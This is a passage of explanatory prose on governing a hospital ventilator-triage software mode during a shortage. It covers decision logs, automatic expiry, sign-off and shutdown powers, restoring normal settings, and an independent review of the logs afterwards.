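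For each decision, the program logs the time, the version of the rule, every input and its source, any missing results, the ranking, the lottery draw, the people who decided and the reasons for any override. It also records what happened to the patient who went without. The doctor writes a separate note in the patient's own record, because the family may ask for it and should not receive details about other patients.

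Automatic expiry ends crisis mode if nobody remembers to. If the shortage ends at a random point in the approval period, a 24-hour limit leaves the mode running for 12 hours too long on average, and a weekly limit for three and a half days. Daily renewal takes managers' time, and if they forget, crisis mode lapses during a shortage and doctors go back to choosing patients on their own. A reminder four hours before expiry and a named deputy for each signatory reduce that risk.

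Two officers must sign to start crisis mode, but either of them, or the state, should be able to end it as soon as the shortage is over. The triage team should be able to pause the ranking at once if it finds a fault, and use the paper version in the meantime. Nobody should be able to end crisis mode merely because it looks bad, since switching off the software while the hospital still has too few ventilators only hides the choices about who gets one.

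On Thursday, the triage team first goes through the list of people who went without a ventilator and offers one to anyone who still needs it and wants it. The usual rules on withdrawing treatment apply again to patients on time-limited trials. Technical staff restore the normal settings from a saved copy and run ordinary test cases to check that no crisis threshold remains.

People who took no part in the decisions should review the log within a month. They should ask whether another hospital had spare ventilators on Monday, how many refused patients survived, whether overrides favoured any group, and whether Wednesday's renewal was necessary. They should also interview the families and the staff, because a log can't show whether anyone explained the decision properly. The health department should publish the findings, without patients' details, and decide whether to change the rule before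 any hospital uses it again.
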